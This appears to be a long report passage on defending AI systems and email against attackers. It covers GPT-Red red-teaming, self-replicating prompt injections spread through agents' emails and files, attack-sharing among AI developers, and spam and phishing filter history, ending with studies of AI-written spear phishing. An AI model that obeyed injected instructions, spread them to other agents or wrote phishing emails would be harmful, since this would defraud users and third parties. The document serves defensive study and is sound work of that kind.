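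GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). Against an agent running a vending machine, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI used what GPT-Red found to train GPT-5.6, which failed in only 0.05 per cent of hard tests with direct prompt injections. But this training should help most with the kinds of attack GPT-Red finds, so a test with an unfamiliar attacker would be more informative.

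Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has kept GPT-Red to itself because it works too well to release. This keeps it away from criminals, but also prevents smaller companies from using it to test their own agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. In a simulation, agents put the malicious instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist these attacks. Defenders would want to find such a worm in a simulation first, because attacks could increase very quickly once it was released. But training future models doesn't protect the ones already in use. Outside commentators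 recommended limiting which agents can write and send things, which companies can do immediately.

Searching for attacks shortens the window only for those it finds. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* acknowledges that automated attackers have often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The company says the Atlas attacker found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed, so this has improved. Still, if the search finds 60 per cent of attacks early enough to reduce their windows to zero, the other 40 per cent have the same windows as before. Those may well be the attacks least like anything the defender has seen, which would also make them the hardest to notice in the logs.

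The search can also waste effort, because it finds some attacks that no outsider would have thought of, and fixing those prevents no harm. In Böhme and Moore's model, this is a reason to wait, but it is a weaker reason when a program can search with little effort and one round of training can deal with many attacks.

### Retaking a system that may already be lost

If an attacker has stolen an agent's password, or planted instructions in the notes the agent keeps between tasks, the defender may find nothing in the logs to respond to. The defender can still change the password or wipe the notes from time to time. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies how often to do this.

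In their game, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one system. Either can make a move at any time to take control, at a fixed cost, but neither can see who has control without moving. Each wants to be in control for as much of the time as possible while spending little on moves.

Suppose both move at regular intervals from a random starting point, with the defender making d moves a day and the attacker a, where d is at least as large as a. The attacker moves in a fraction a/d of the intervals between the defender's moves, and on average then keeps control for half the interval. If each of the defender's moves costs as much as k days of control are worth, the defender's benefit is

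1 − a/(2d) − kd

The second term is the share of time lost to the attacker, and the third is the cost of the defender's moves.

If a password reset costs the defender the equivalent of one day of control and a theft costs the attacker ten, the game has an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing how often it acts. The defender resets the password every 20 days and the attacker steals it every 200. The attacker has control 5 per cent of the time, which exactly equals the cost of the thefts, and the defender's benefit after the cost of resets is 0.90. If the defender reset the password every 18 days instead, a theft would give the attacker nine days of control on average at a cost of ten, so a rational attacker would give up. Resetting it every day would also keep the attacker out, but would cost as much as control of the system is worth.

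The defender has an advantage when its moves take fewer resources than the attacker's. If each move uses resources worth ten days of control, each side moves every 20 days and has control half the time, for a net gain of zero. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* making the defender's moves easier, for example by running software on virtual machines that staff can restore from a clean copy in minutes. They also suggest making the attacker's moves harder, for example by splitting a secret across several servers so that a thief has to break into all of them. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes later versions of the game with several systems, including one in which the attacker must take control of all of them.

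Regular resets fail against an attacker who learns when the last one happened. A thief who finds that the old password has stopped working can steal the new one straight away and use it for nearly the whole interval. Bowers and colleagues criticise the common policy of changing passwords every 90 days for this reason. With regular resets, the defender in the example would have to change the password more often than every ten days to make this unprofitable. The defender can instead vary the intervals at random. For one way of doing this, Bowers and colleagues report a benefit of about 0.13 when the two sides' moves cost the same and 0.75 when the attacker's cost four times as much.

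van Dijk and colleagues left open how best to play when both sides adapt. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to move, based on what the player has learned about the opponent.

FlipIt applies well to passwords, because a new password locks out any thief, including one the defender doesn't know about. It applies less well to a chatbot's filter, because a jailbreak the defender hasn't found will usually still work after an update. Updating more often therefore helps only if there are new fixes to include.

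### How often to update a filter

A provider that updates its filter on a schedule has to balance the harm done while finished fixes wait against the cost of each update. In the card-fraud example, an open jailbreak costs victims £2,000 a day. Suppose a new one appears every ten days on average, and each update costs the company £900 in testing and mistakes. If it updates every T days, a fix waits T/2 days on average, and the total daily cost is

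900/T + 100T

Updating every three days is cheapest, at £600 a day. Daily updates would cost £1,000 a day and monthly ones £3,030. If each use did a hundred times as much harm, the cheapest interval would be a tenth as long, about seven hours, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm. The company could also release urgent fixes at once and save the rest for the next scheduled update.

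If a single use of an attack could be catastrophic, no interval between detection and a fix is short enough. A developer that needs a month to bring a rising risk back down, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, has to act on forecasts of that risk.

The £900 is the hardest number to estimate, because much of the cost falls on users. Every update can introduce new errors. An update that makes a filter wrongly refuse an extra 0.01 per cent of a billion requests would cause 100,000 more refusals, and a quick test on a few thousand prompts would probably miss the change. Small increases can also compound. If a filter refuses 0.05 per cent of requests and each daily update raises that rate by 1 per cent of its current value, it would refuse about 1.9 per cent after a year. Peng and colleagues guarded against this by adjusting the retrained guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate the same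 on the training data. Doing so after every update would stop the rate from rising, but the filter might then miss more attacks.

Retraining can also make a filter worse at resisting old attacks, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. RapidResponseBench doesn't measure this, because the filter learns all six attack strategies in the same update. Old jailbreaks stay on the internet, so attackers can try them again after each update with little effort. The provider can keep old attacks in the training data and test every new version on them, but both take longer as the collection grows. Without retraining, though, the filter's accuracy falls as attacks change, just as a malware detector's does.

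Frequent updates also give attackers more to learn from. Someone who sends the same hundred prompts after every update can see which ones have stopped working, and therefore what the provider has noticed. They can then reword those and keep using the others. Failed attempts can also help attackers. In Tensor Trust, an attack succeeded only if the model replied "access granted" and nothing else. When a reply began with those words but continued, the same attacker broke in within the next hour 58 per cent of the time, almost always with a different text.

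A provider can make it harder for attackers to learn from its fixes by giving the same plain refusal whatever triggered it, by varying when it updates, or by releasing several fixes together so that attackers can't easily tell them apart. But holding fixes back leaves the system exposed for longer, so it makes sense only for attacks that few people are using.

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a provider responds may design attacks to exploit that response. For example, they could write jailbreaks in the style of ordinary complaints about stolen cards and let the provider detect them. If the provider automatically trained its filter on these, the next version might turn away real customers whose cards had been stolen. Testing each update on real complaints should catch the problem, but an attacker who sends enough of these jailbreaks can still slow down every fix.

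## Sharing attack trends between defenders

Blocking an attack at one company doesn't stop it elsewhere. Someone whose jailbreak no longer works on one company's chatbot can try it on another's, and the second company has to discover the jailbreak for itself unless the first shares what it knows.

### What defenders can share

| What they share | Example | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
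| Account and network indicators | The internet address or payment card of a banned user | Often only a day for an internet address, longer for things that are expensive to replace |
| Attack examples | The text of a working jailbreak | Until every recipient has fixed it, and afterwards as a test for new versions |
| Descriptions of technique | "The request is part of a table for the model to complete" | Until attackers abandon the method, which may take years |
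| Trained detectors | A classifier trained on one company's attack logs | Until attacks change enough to get past it |

Indicators are the easiest to use, because software can block an address without anyone understanding the attack, but attackers can replace them with little effort. A description of the attack stays useful for longer but takes more work, since the recipient has to build a defence from it. Generating variants, as Peng and colleagues did, would help. Companies can't share some detectors at all. A probe, for instance, works only on the model whose internal activity it was trained on.

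In ordinary cybersecurity, defenders mostly share indicators, such as addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which go out of date fastest. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 10 million public records in a standard format that also has fields for attackers, malware and techniques. More than 90 per cent of the records were indicators. In the newer version of the format, 98 per cent of the indicators described the pattern of attack only in free text, which software can't easily act on. Contributors also made up their own names for malware families, so 60 per cent of the families in the records matched nothing in the reference lists.

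### What pooling adds

Suppose someone uses a new jailbreak once against each of five companies, and each company independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that all five miss it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 23 per cent. If any company that notices tells the others, each company is more than four times as likely to learn about the jailbreak as it would be alone.

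Sharing helps less if the companies tend to miss the same jailbreaks. In every row of the table below, a company working alone notices 5 per cent of jailbreaks.

| Jailbreaks that no company can see | Chance that a company notices one of the rest | Chance that at least one of five notices a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% |

In the last row, all five companies notice exactly the same jailbreaks, so sharing adds nothing. Companies that buy the same detector, or train their own on the same public jailbreaks, may overlap more than they realise in what they detect.

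Sharing also saves time if warnings arrive quickly enough. The company in the card-fraud example takes 12 hours to notice a jailbreak that people use 40 times a day, and another 24 to fix it. If five such companies face the same jailbreak and share at once, one of them will notice it after about 2.4 hours on average, shortening the exposure window from 36 hours to about 26. If warnings take two days to arrive, most of the companies will already have found the jailbreak. But when people use a jailbreak only once every five days at each company, sharing cuts the average time to notice from 100 days to 20, and a two-day delay hardly matters.

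### The record of older exchanges

In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues measured how much six Google services could have learned from one another. Over two weeks in April 2015, the services reported abuse, including spam, fake accounts, fake YouTube likes and malicious websites, from 45 million internet addresses. For each pair of services, the researchers calculated how much of the abuse at one came from addresses that the other had flagged within the same 24 hours.

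On average, a service could have caught 14 per cent of its abuse this way. The figure was highest for fake accounts, at 43 per cent, because many of the addresses that created them had also failed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. People fail these tests too, and when Thomas and colleagues counted only addresses that failed more than 90 per cent of the time, the 43 per cent fell to 10 per cent.

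Blocking every flagged address would have shut out many innocent people, because 62 per cent of the addresses also carried legitimate traffic. A whole office can share one address, and an internet provider may reassign an attacker's address to another customer the next day. Thomas and colleagues estimate that blocking based on another service's reports would have turned away between 6 and 16 per cent of legitimate new users, though some of these may have been undetected abusers. They suggest that each service feed shared reports into its own classifier instead of blocking on them outright.

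In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues examined 47 lists of suspicious IP addresses and eight of malicious files, from free, commercial and members-only sources, between December 2017 and July 2018. The lists hardly overlapped. Of the addresses listed as scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73 per cent appeared on only one list. For botnets, malware, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws, the figure was over 97 per cent.

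Low overlap means that each list adds something new to a pool, but it can also mean that each list covers very little. Li and colleagues checked coverage with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so the telescope can record scanning across the whole internet. In three months it detected about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning lists combined contained 1.7 per cent of them. Even among scanners that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the lists covered only about 10 per cent.

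The lists were also slow to add addresses. Most had a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first detected an address, and one had a median delay of almost nine. In the Google data, 66 per cent of abusive addresses were active on only one of the 14 days, so a list with that delay would add most of them after the abuse had stopped. Twenty-one of the 47 lists also wrongly included addresses belonging to popular websites, such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that blocked every address on such a list would have cut off access to those sites.

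Paying more doesn't seem to solve these problems. The leading commercial services charge more than $100,000 a year. Two of them tracked the same 22 groups of attackers between 2013 and 2018, yet on average only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators for those groups appeared in both. When both listed an indicator, the slower one was more than a month behind on average, though there were only 44 such cases. Customers tended to judge a service by how little of their analysts' time it wasted, and worried much less about what it missed.

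Sharing was more useful against a new kind of threat. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers joined an exchange that published a list of malicious web domains. Bouwman and Le Pochat found in *Helping hands* that existing security systems already knew 58.4 per cent of the domains on the list, but only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19.

These results are probably a fair guide to what AI companies would gain by sharing IP addresses, but they probably understate the gain from sharing jailbreaks. An address can become harmless overnight if an internet provider reassigns it, but a jailbreak that works on several models can stay useful to attackers for months. AI companies also face much the same attacks, whereas Thomas and colleagues studied whether reports of spam could help to catch fake accounts.

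### Sharing between AI developers

Leading developers share information about attacks mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists permitted uses of the information, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning incident responses.

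By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help because a jailbreak that works on a member's model may first appear on a non-member's. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures for coverage, delay or false alarms, so outsiders cannot compare its sharing with the older exchanges.

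Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Its criteria include what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. Security teams already use a scale called CVSS to help decide which software flaws to fix first. A developer that receives several hundred jailbreaks from its competitors will need a similar way to prioritize them.

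Defenders can describe attack techniques using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It gives each technique, such as prompt injection or jailbreaking, a standard name and number, and describes real cases. Shared names should prevent some of the confusion that Jin and colleagues found in malware records. In 2024, MITRE also launched a scheme that lets companies submit AI incidents and receive anonymised reports of other companies' incidents.

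In August 2026, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for another exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre.

### What governments collect

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres through which banks and hospitals exchange warnings. A year later it announced a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), members will share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. This should help hospitals and power companies repair their software, but the group isn't a channel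 for sharing jailbreaks.

In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the plans left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the most obvious experience of this work. The task force met in November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a discussion of possible approaches, with no new rule or legal protection yet.

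Europe and California have made some reports compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the first report. Signatories must file it within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to someone's health.

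California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Neither set of rules does much to shorten other developers' exposure windows. A jailbreak that hasn't yet caused serious harm usually wouldn't count as an incident, and the reports go to officials, who may not pass them on. California's office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing is better suited to near misses and early warnings, and that too broad a reporting duty would overwhelm officials with unimportant cases. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow,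 but the concern about volume is reasonable given how many flags a large provider's detectors raise.

### Why companies hold back

A conversation that contains a jailbreak may also contain a lot of personal information, and a list of banned accounts will include some innocent people. A company can protect these people by sharing only the technique or an invented example. But then the recipients can't check whether the same attacker has an account with them, which is often what they most want to know.

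In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks and protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. EconoTimes reports that the law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress also wrote it with attacks on computers in mind, so it may not cover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin.

Competition law is another worry, because rivals who meet to exchange information could also agree to fix prices or keep out newcomers. The 2015 Act exempts sharing information about cyber threats from US antitrust law. The Forum relies on a narrow agreement that specifies the categories of information covered and lists the permitted uses.

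The same limits are meant to reassure members that rivals won't exploit what they learn. But it is probably hard to check how a competitor uses a description of a weakness. Companies may also fear that regulators will punish them for what they disclose. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that taking part in an exchange not trigger a duty to report, and the US task force has discussed letting operators disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

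Free-riding is harder to prevent. If one of the five companies reads the others' warnings but never sends any, it still learns about a jailbreak with probability 0.23, because it also knows what its own staff have found. The probability for each of the other four falls to 0.19. If the company then dismisses its detection team, its own probability also falls to 0.19, but that is nearly four times what it would be if it kept the team and received no warnings.

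Information sharing against cybercrime has long depended on goodwill. In *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, van Eeten describes a volunteer defence made up of security companies, infrastructure operators and vigilantes. The Forum has only six members, so it can presumably notice which of them never contribute and threaten to exclude them. That would be much harder in an exchange with thousands of members, and a legal duty to report may be the only way to make some companies contribute.

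Attackers are also more likely to learn what defenders can detect if the exchange is large. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the shared material in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 6 per cent with six members and 95 per cent with 300. An attacker might also join under a false identity and submit false reports to corrupt other members' filters. When the Forum considers material too sensitive to publish, it shares it only within a trusted group, which reduces these risks but leaves smaller developers without the material. A compromise is to publish general descriptions of techniques, as MITRE does, and share working examples and detectors only with companies that have agreed to protect them.

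## Spam and phishing

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something. In a phishing email, the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to get a password or a payment. Email providers have filtered both for more than twenty years, mostly by watching what arrives and adjusting the filter in response, and researchers have measured how well this works.

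### Rules, statistics and disguises

Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) notes that legitimate emails sometimes contain those words, and that spammers soon started writing "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" instead. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Graham describes spending six months on better rules. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of his other mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate email.

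Graham, a programmer, then tried statistics. His filter counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that an email containing the word was spam. For each new email, it combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5. For two words with probabilities a and b, the combined probability is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

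In Graham's mail, an email containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. Together, the two words give a probability of 0.9997. His filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate email, though he tested it only on his own mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham credits two 1998 conference papers with the idea.

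Misspelling a word doesn't fool such a filter for long. Hardly any legitimate email contains "V1agra", so after a few examples it becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Adding innocent words works better, because a word with a probability of 0.01 exactly cancels one with 0.99, so Graham proposed training a separate filter on each person's mail. He often got emails about the programming language Lisp, which made "Lisp" an innocent word for him. A spammer writing to a million strangers couldn't know which words would work for each of them.

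Spammers also began putting the whole message in a picture and varying the picture at random, as the conference talk *The game goes on* (2006) describes. The security company Kaspersky considered graphics the distinguishing feature of spam that year. A filter that read only words could do little with a picture, but one that also read the email's headers, as Graham's did, still had some evidence.

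Graham wanted every email program to have a second delete button, for spam, so that the filter could learn from each press. Large providers also pooled their users' reports. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of an email to one provider's users, one in a thousand of those who see it reports it, and the provider blocks it after 20 reports. On average, 20,000 of the million recipients see the email before the provider blocks it. If the same million copies went to 20,000 small companies with 50 users each, a typical company would get no reports.

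Spammers responded by making every copy different, so providers had to learn what the copies had in common, such as their links. Spammers could also open their own accounts and mark their spam as legitimate.

### The best reply to a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which each side works out its best reply to the other. The filter adds up the evidence from every word and blocks an email if the total is above a threshold. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses one point for each word added.

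The spammer knows how much each word counts and looks for the changes that lose the fewest points and still bring the total below the threshold. Suppose an email is 6 units over the threshold and each of the most innocent words lowers the total by 1.5. Four words are enough, so the spammer loses 4 points and gains 20. If the email were 40 units over, it would need 27 words, and the spammer would lose 27 points to gain 20.

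The filter then adjusts to this strategy. When an email looks innocent, the filter computes which original spams the spammer would have turned into exactly this email, and counts their probabilities as evidence that it is spam. An email that falls just below the threshold because of a few very innocent words therefore looks suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the spammer's and the filter's strategies on messages from a linguistics mailing list and the spam it received. These results are for a filter that treats blocking a legitimate email as ten times worse than missing a spam.

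| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate emails blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Standard | Adds innocent words | 481 | 2 |
| Expects the spammer's reply | Adds innocent words | 93 | 0 |
| Standard | Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Expects the spammer's reply | Replaces words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The spammer got every spam email past the standard filter by adding at most 20 words. The improved filter completely countered this attack and blocked fewer legitimate emails than before. Its design assumed that a spammer would disguise any email that looked like spam, so an undisguised email was more likely to be genuine. The improved filter was less effective against synonyms, missing 34 per cent of the spam, compared with 20 per cent before the attack.

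The improved filter did so well partly because it was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer would behave. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, with the spammer adding words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer used a set of innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then dropped them. Once they no longer appeared in spam, the filter learned to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer brought them back. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to automate much of the work of updating filters, but thought that people would always have to do some of it.

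### Which tricks died out

Spammers abandoned many of their tricks. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran about three years of spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter that checks each email for hundreds of known signs of spam. They tracked how common each sign was from month to month. Irwin and Friedman give the totals in *Spam Construction Trends*. Of 495 signs, 48 per cent had disappeared or nearly disappeared by the end, 13 per cent remained in steady use, and 39 per cent fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

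Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam emails collected in South Africa. About half the signs died out there too, but 31 per cent persisted. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own, which may explain some of the difference.

Spammers can abandon a trick for reasons unrelated to filters, so Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, looked at what happened to each trick after SpamAssassin began checking for it. They ran six versions of the filter, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam emails from 1998 to 2010.

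Most tricks became less common once a version of SpamAssassin could detect them. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13 per cent of spam to 1 per cent. But illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, and their use didn't drop for good until after 2008. Spammers also hid words from filters using HTML, the code that formats many emails. This trick had started to decline by the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin began checking for it in 2004, though other filters may have caught it earlier.

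The tricks that lasted seem to have been harder for spammers to give up. Five of the ten signs that Calais Guerra and colleagues list as surviving detection concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. Spammers sent much of their email from hijacked home computers, which often introduced themselves differently from ordinary mail servers. Replacing a network of hijacked computers takes much more work than rewriting a subject line.

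Each version except the oldest, which had no earlier one to compete with, did best on spam from the year before its release. The filter's developers had written their rules for spam they had already seen, and spammers then changed their methods. But old kinds of spam kept circulating, and in 2010 older versions still did better than the newest of the six on 40 per cent of spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters, since a provider faces many spammers at once and some never update their methods.

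### Twelve million emails per sale

Graham predicted that good filters would eventually make spam unprofitable and spammers would then stop sending it. To find out how much money spam made, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam (*Spamalytics*, 2008). They ran eight of the machines that passed orders from Storm's operators to the computers sending the email. In some of those orders, they replaced the link to an online pharmacy with a link to their own copy of the site, which took no payments.

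| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimated) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. Advertisers for such pharmacies typically kept about half, or $3.93. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost a little under $80, so anyone paying that price would have lost nearly all their money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and that their profits might be small enough for a new defence to hurt them. They estimated revenue of about $3.5 million a year for the whole botnet, but the estimate rests on only 28 sales, and chance alone could have changed it by a third or more.

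The researchers also had Storm send the spam to their own test accounts. About one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly permissive setting, let through about one in 760. These figures come from one campaign and don't rank the filters in general. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter, so spammers could stay in business by reaching the people with the worst protection, even when nearly all their other email failed.

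In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu studied 5.5 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013 and concluded that the spam trade had become more erratic but wasn't dying.

### Servers are easier to replace than banks

In November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of several large botnets. The hijacked computers in those botnets could no longer receive commands, and spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once. By late March 2009, Google measured as much spam as before the shutdown. If the volume recovered steadily over those four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

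In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues (2011) looked for something that spammers would find harder to replace. They collected three months of spam, traced the servers and web addresses it relied on, and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money. Payment records were available for 76 purchases, and 13 banks had processed those card payments for the sellers. When the researchers weighted each seller by the amount of spam advertising it, they found that three banks handled 95 per cent of the trade in drugs, software and counterfeit goods.

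A spammer could buy a new web address for less than a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies, but opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks. Even middlemen who specialised in such accounts needed at least five days, and they held back some of the money in case of problems. The researchers kept buying for four months after the study and found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

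Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank by making one purchase, much faster than the seller could find another bank. This would let defenders respond faster than attackers could adapt, which is rare in spam defense.

Owners of counterfeited brands took a related approach and complained to Visa. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that banks' contracts with Visa and MasterCard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the card company warns the merchant's bank of a possible fine, and the bank investigates.

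The sellers adapted to this as well. In a conference talk, McCoy (2016) described how the sellers' payment processors had built systems to detect and block investigators' test purchases, and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. The sellers now faced false alarms, since every real customer they blocked cost them a sale.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting the end of spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Cutting sellers off from their banks also does little against phishing, since a thief with someone's password doesn't need an account that accepts card payments.

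### Phishing moves faster than blocklists

In the Storm campaign, most visits to the pharmacy came within a day of the email, but a tenth came between a week and a month later. Blocklists, which mail servers use to reject email from known spam sources, often took effect faster. Of the hijacked computers added to one major blocklist after the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, half were added within 1.5 hours.

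Phishing campaigns are often short, which leaves blocklists little time to respond. In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, Sheng, Wardman and colleagues (2009) tested eight browser tools on 191 phishing sites, starting less than half an hour after each site was discovered. Most of the blocklists caught fewer than 20 per cent of the sites at first. After 12 hours they included between 47 and 83 per cent, but 63 per cent of the campaigns had lasted less than two hours. Two of the tools also checked for suspicious features of the page itself, and they caught significantly more sites at the start. None of the tools wrongly flagged any of 13,458 legitimate addresses, so they could probably have acted sooner, on weaker evidence, without blocking many legitimate sites.

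*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured when victims arrived at phishing pages. These pages often load pictures or other files from the company they imitate, so that company's records can show who visited. Over a year, the researchers recorded 4.8 million victims this way. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Security companies detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived, and browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect.

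The exposure window was therefore about 16 hours, or three-quarters of the average campaign. At least 7.42 per cent of visitors gave away their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. A small number of very successful campaigns accounted for 89 per cent of the victims, so detecting those few sooner would help much more than reducing the average detection time. The method misses phishing pages that load nothing from the real company, and careful phishers may well build their pages that way.

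### Proving who sent an email

Email's original design lets anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder to exploit. With SPF, a domain's owner, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that forgers can't produce without the key. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject emails that fail.

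These checks are a structural defence. If a bank asks receiving servers to reject forgeries and they comply, a phisher can't use the bank's exact address, however convincing the email is. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three standards. Google applies the rule to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to Gmail users. It reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated emails in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent.

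That figure doesn't show how many people avoided being phished, because much of the drop could come from legitimate companies fixing their settings. The rule also lets domain owners use a DMARC policy that asks receiving servers to take no action against forgeries. And a phisher can register an address that looks like the bank's and authenticate it correctly, or send the email from a real account they have broken into. Authentication still helps against these attacks, because a filter can use a domain's past record once the domain's emails are reliably its own, and a newly registered domain has no record.

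### When a model writes the email

With language models, it takes much less work to reword an email or tailor it to one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of phishing emails on 101 volunteers, divided into four groups. AI agents researched the people in one group online and wrote each of them a personal email. In that group, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had helped with, and 12 per cent for generic phishing emails. In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 54 per cent, because the emails and the recipients differed.

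AI's ability to match an expert at writing phishing emails, at almost no cost, matters more than any ability to beat one, because phishers no longer have to choose between sending a poor email to a million people and a good one to a few. They can now send good ones to everybody. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, this is like making it nearly effortless to change a word, and rewording was already the attack that their filter handled worst. Spelling mistakes and repeated phrases, which gave away many older phishing emails, become much less useful as evidence.

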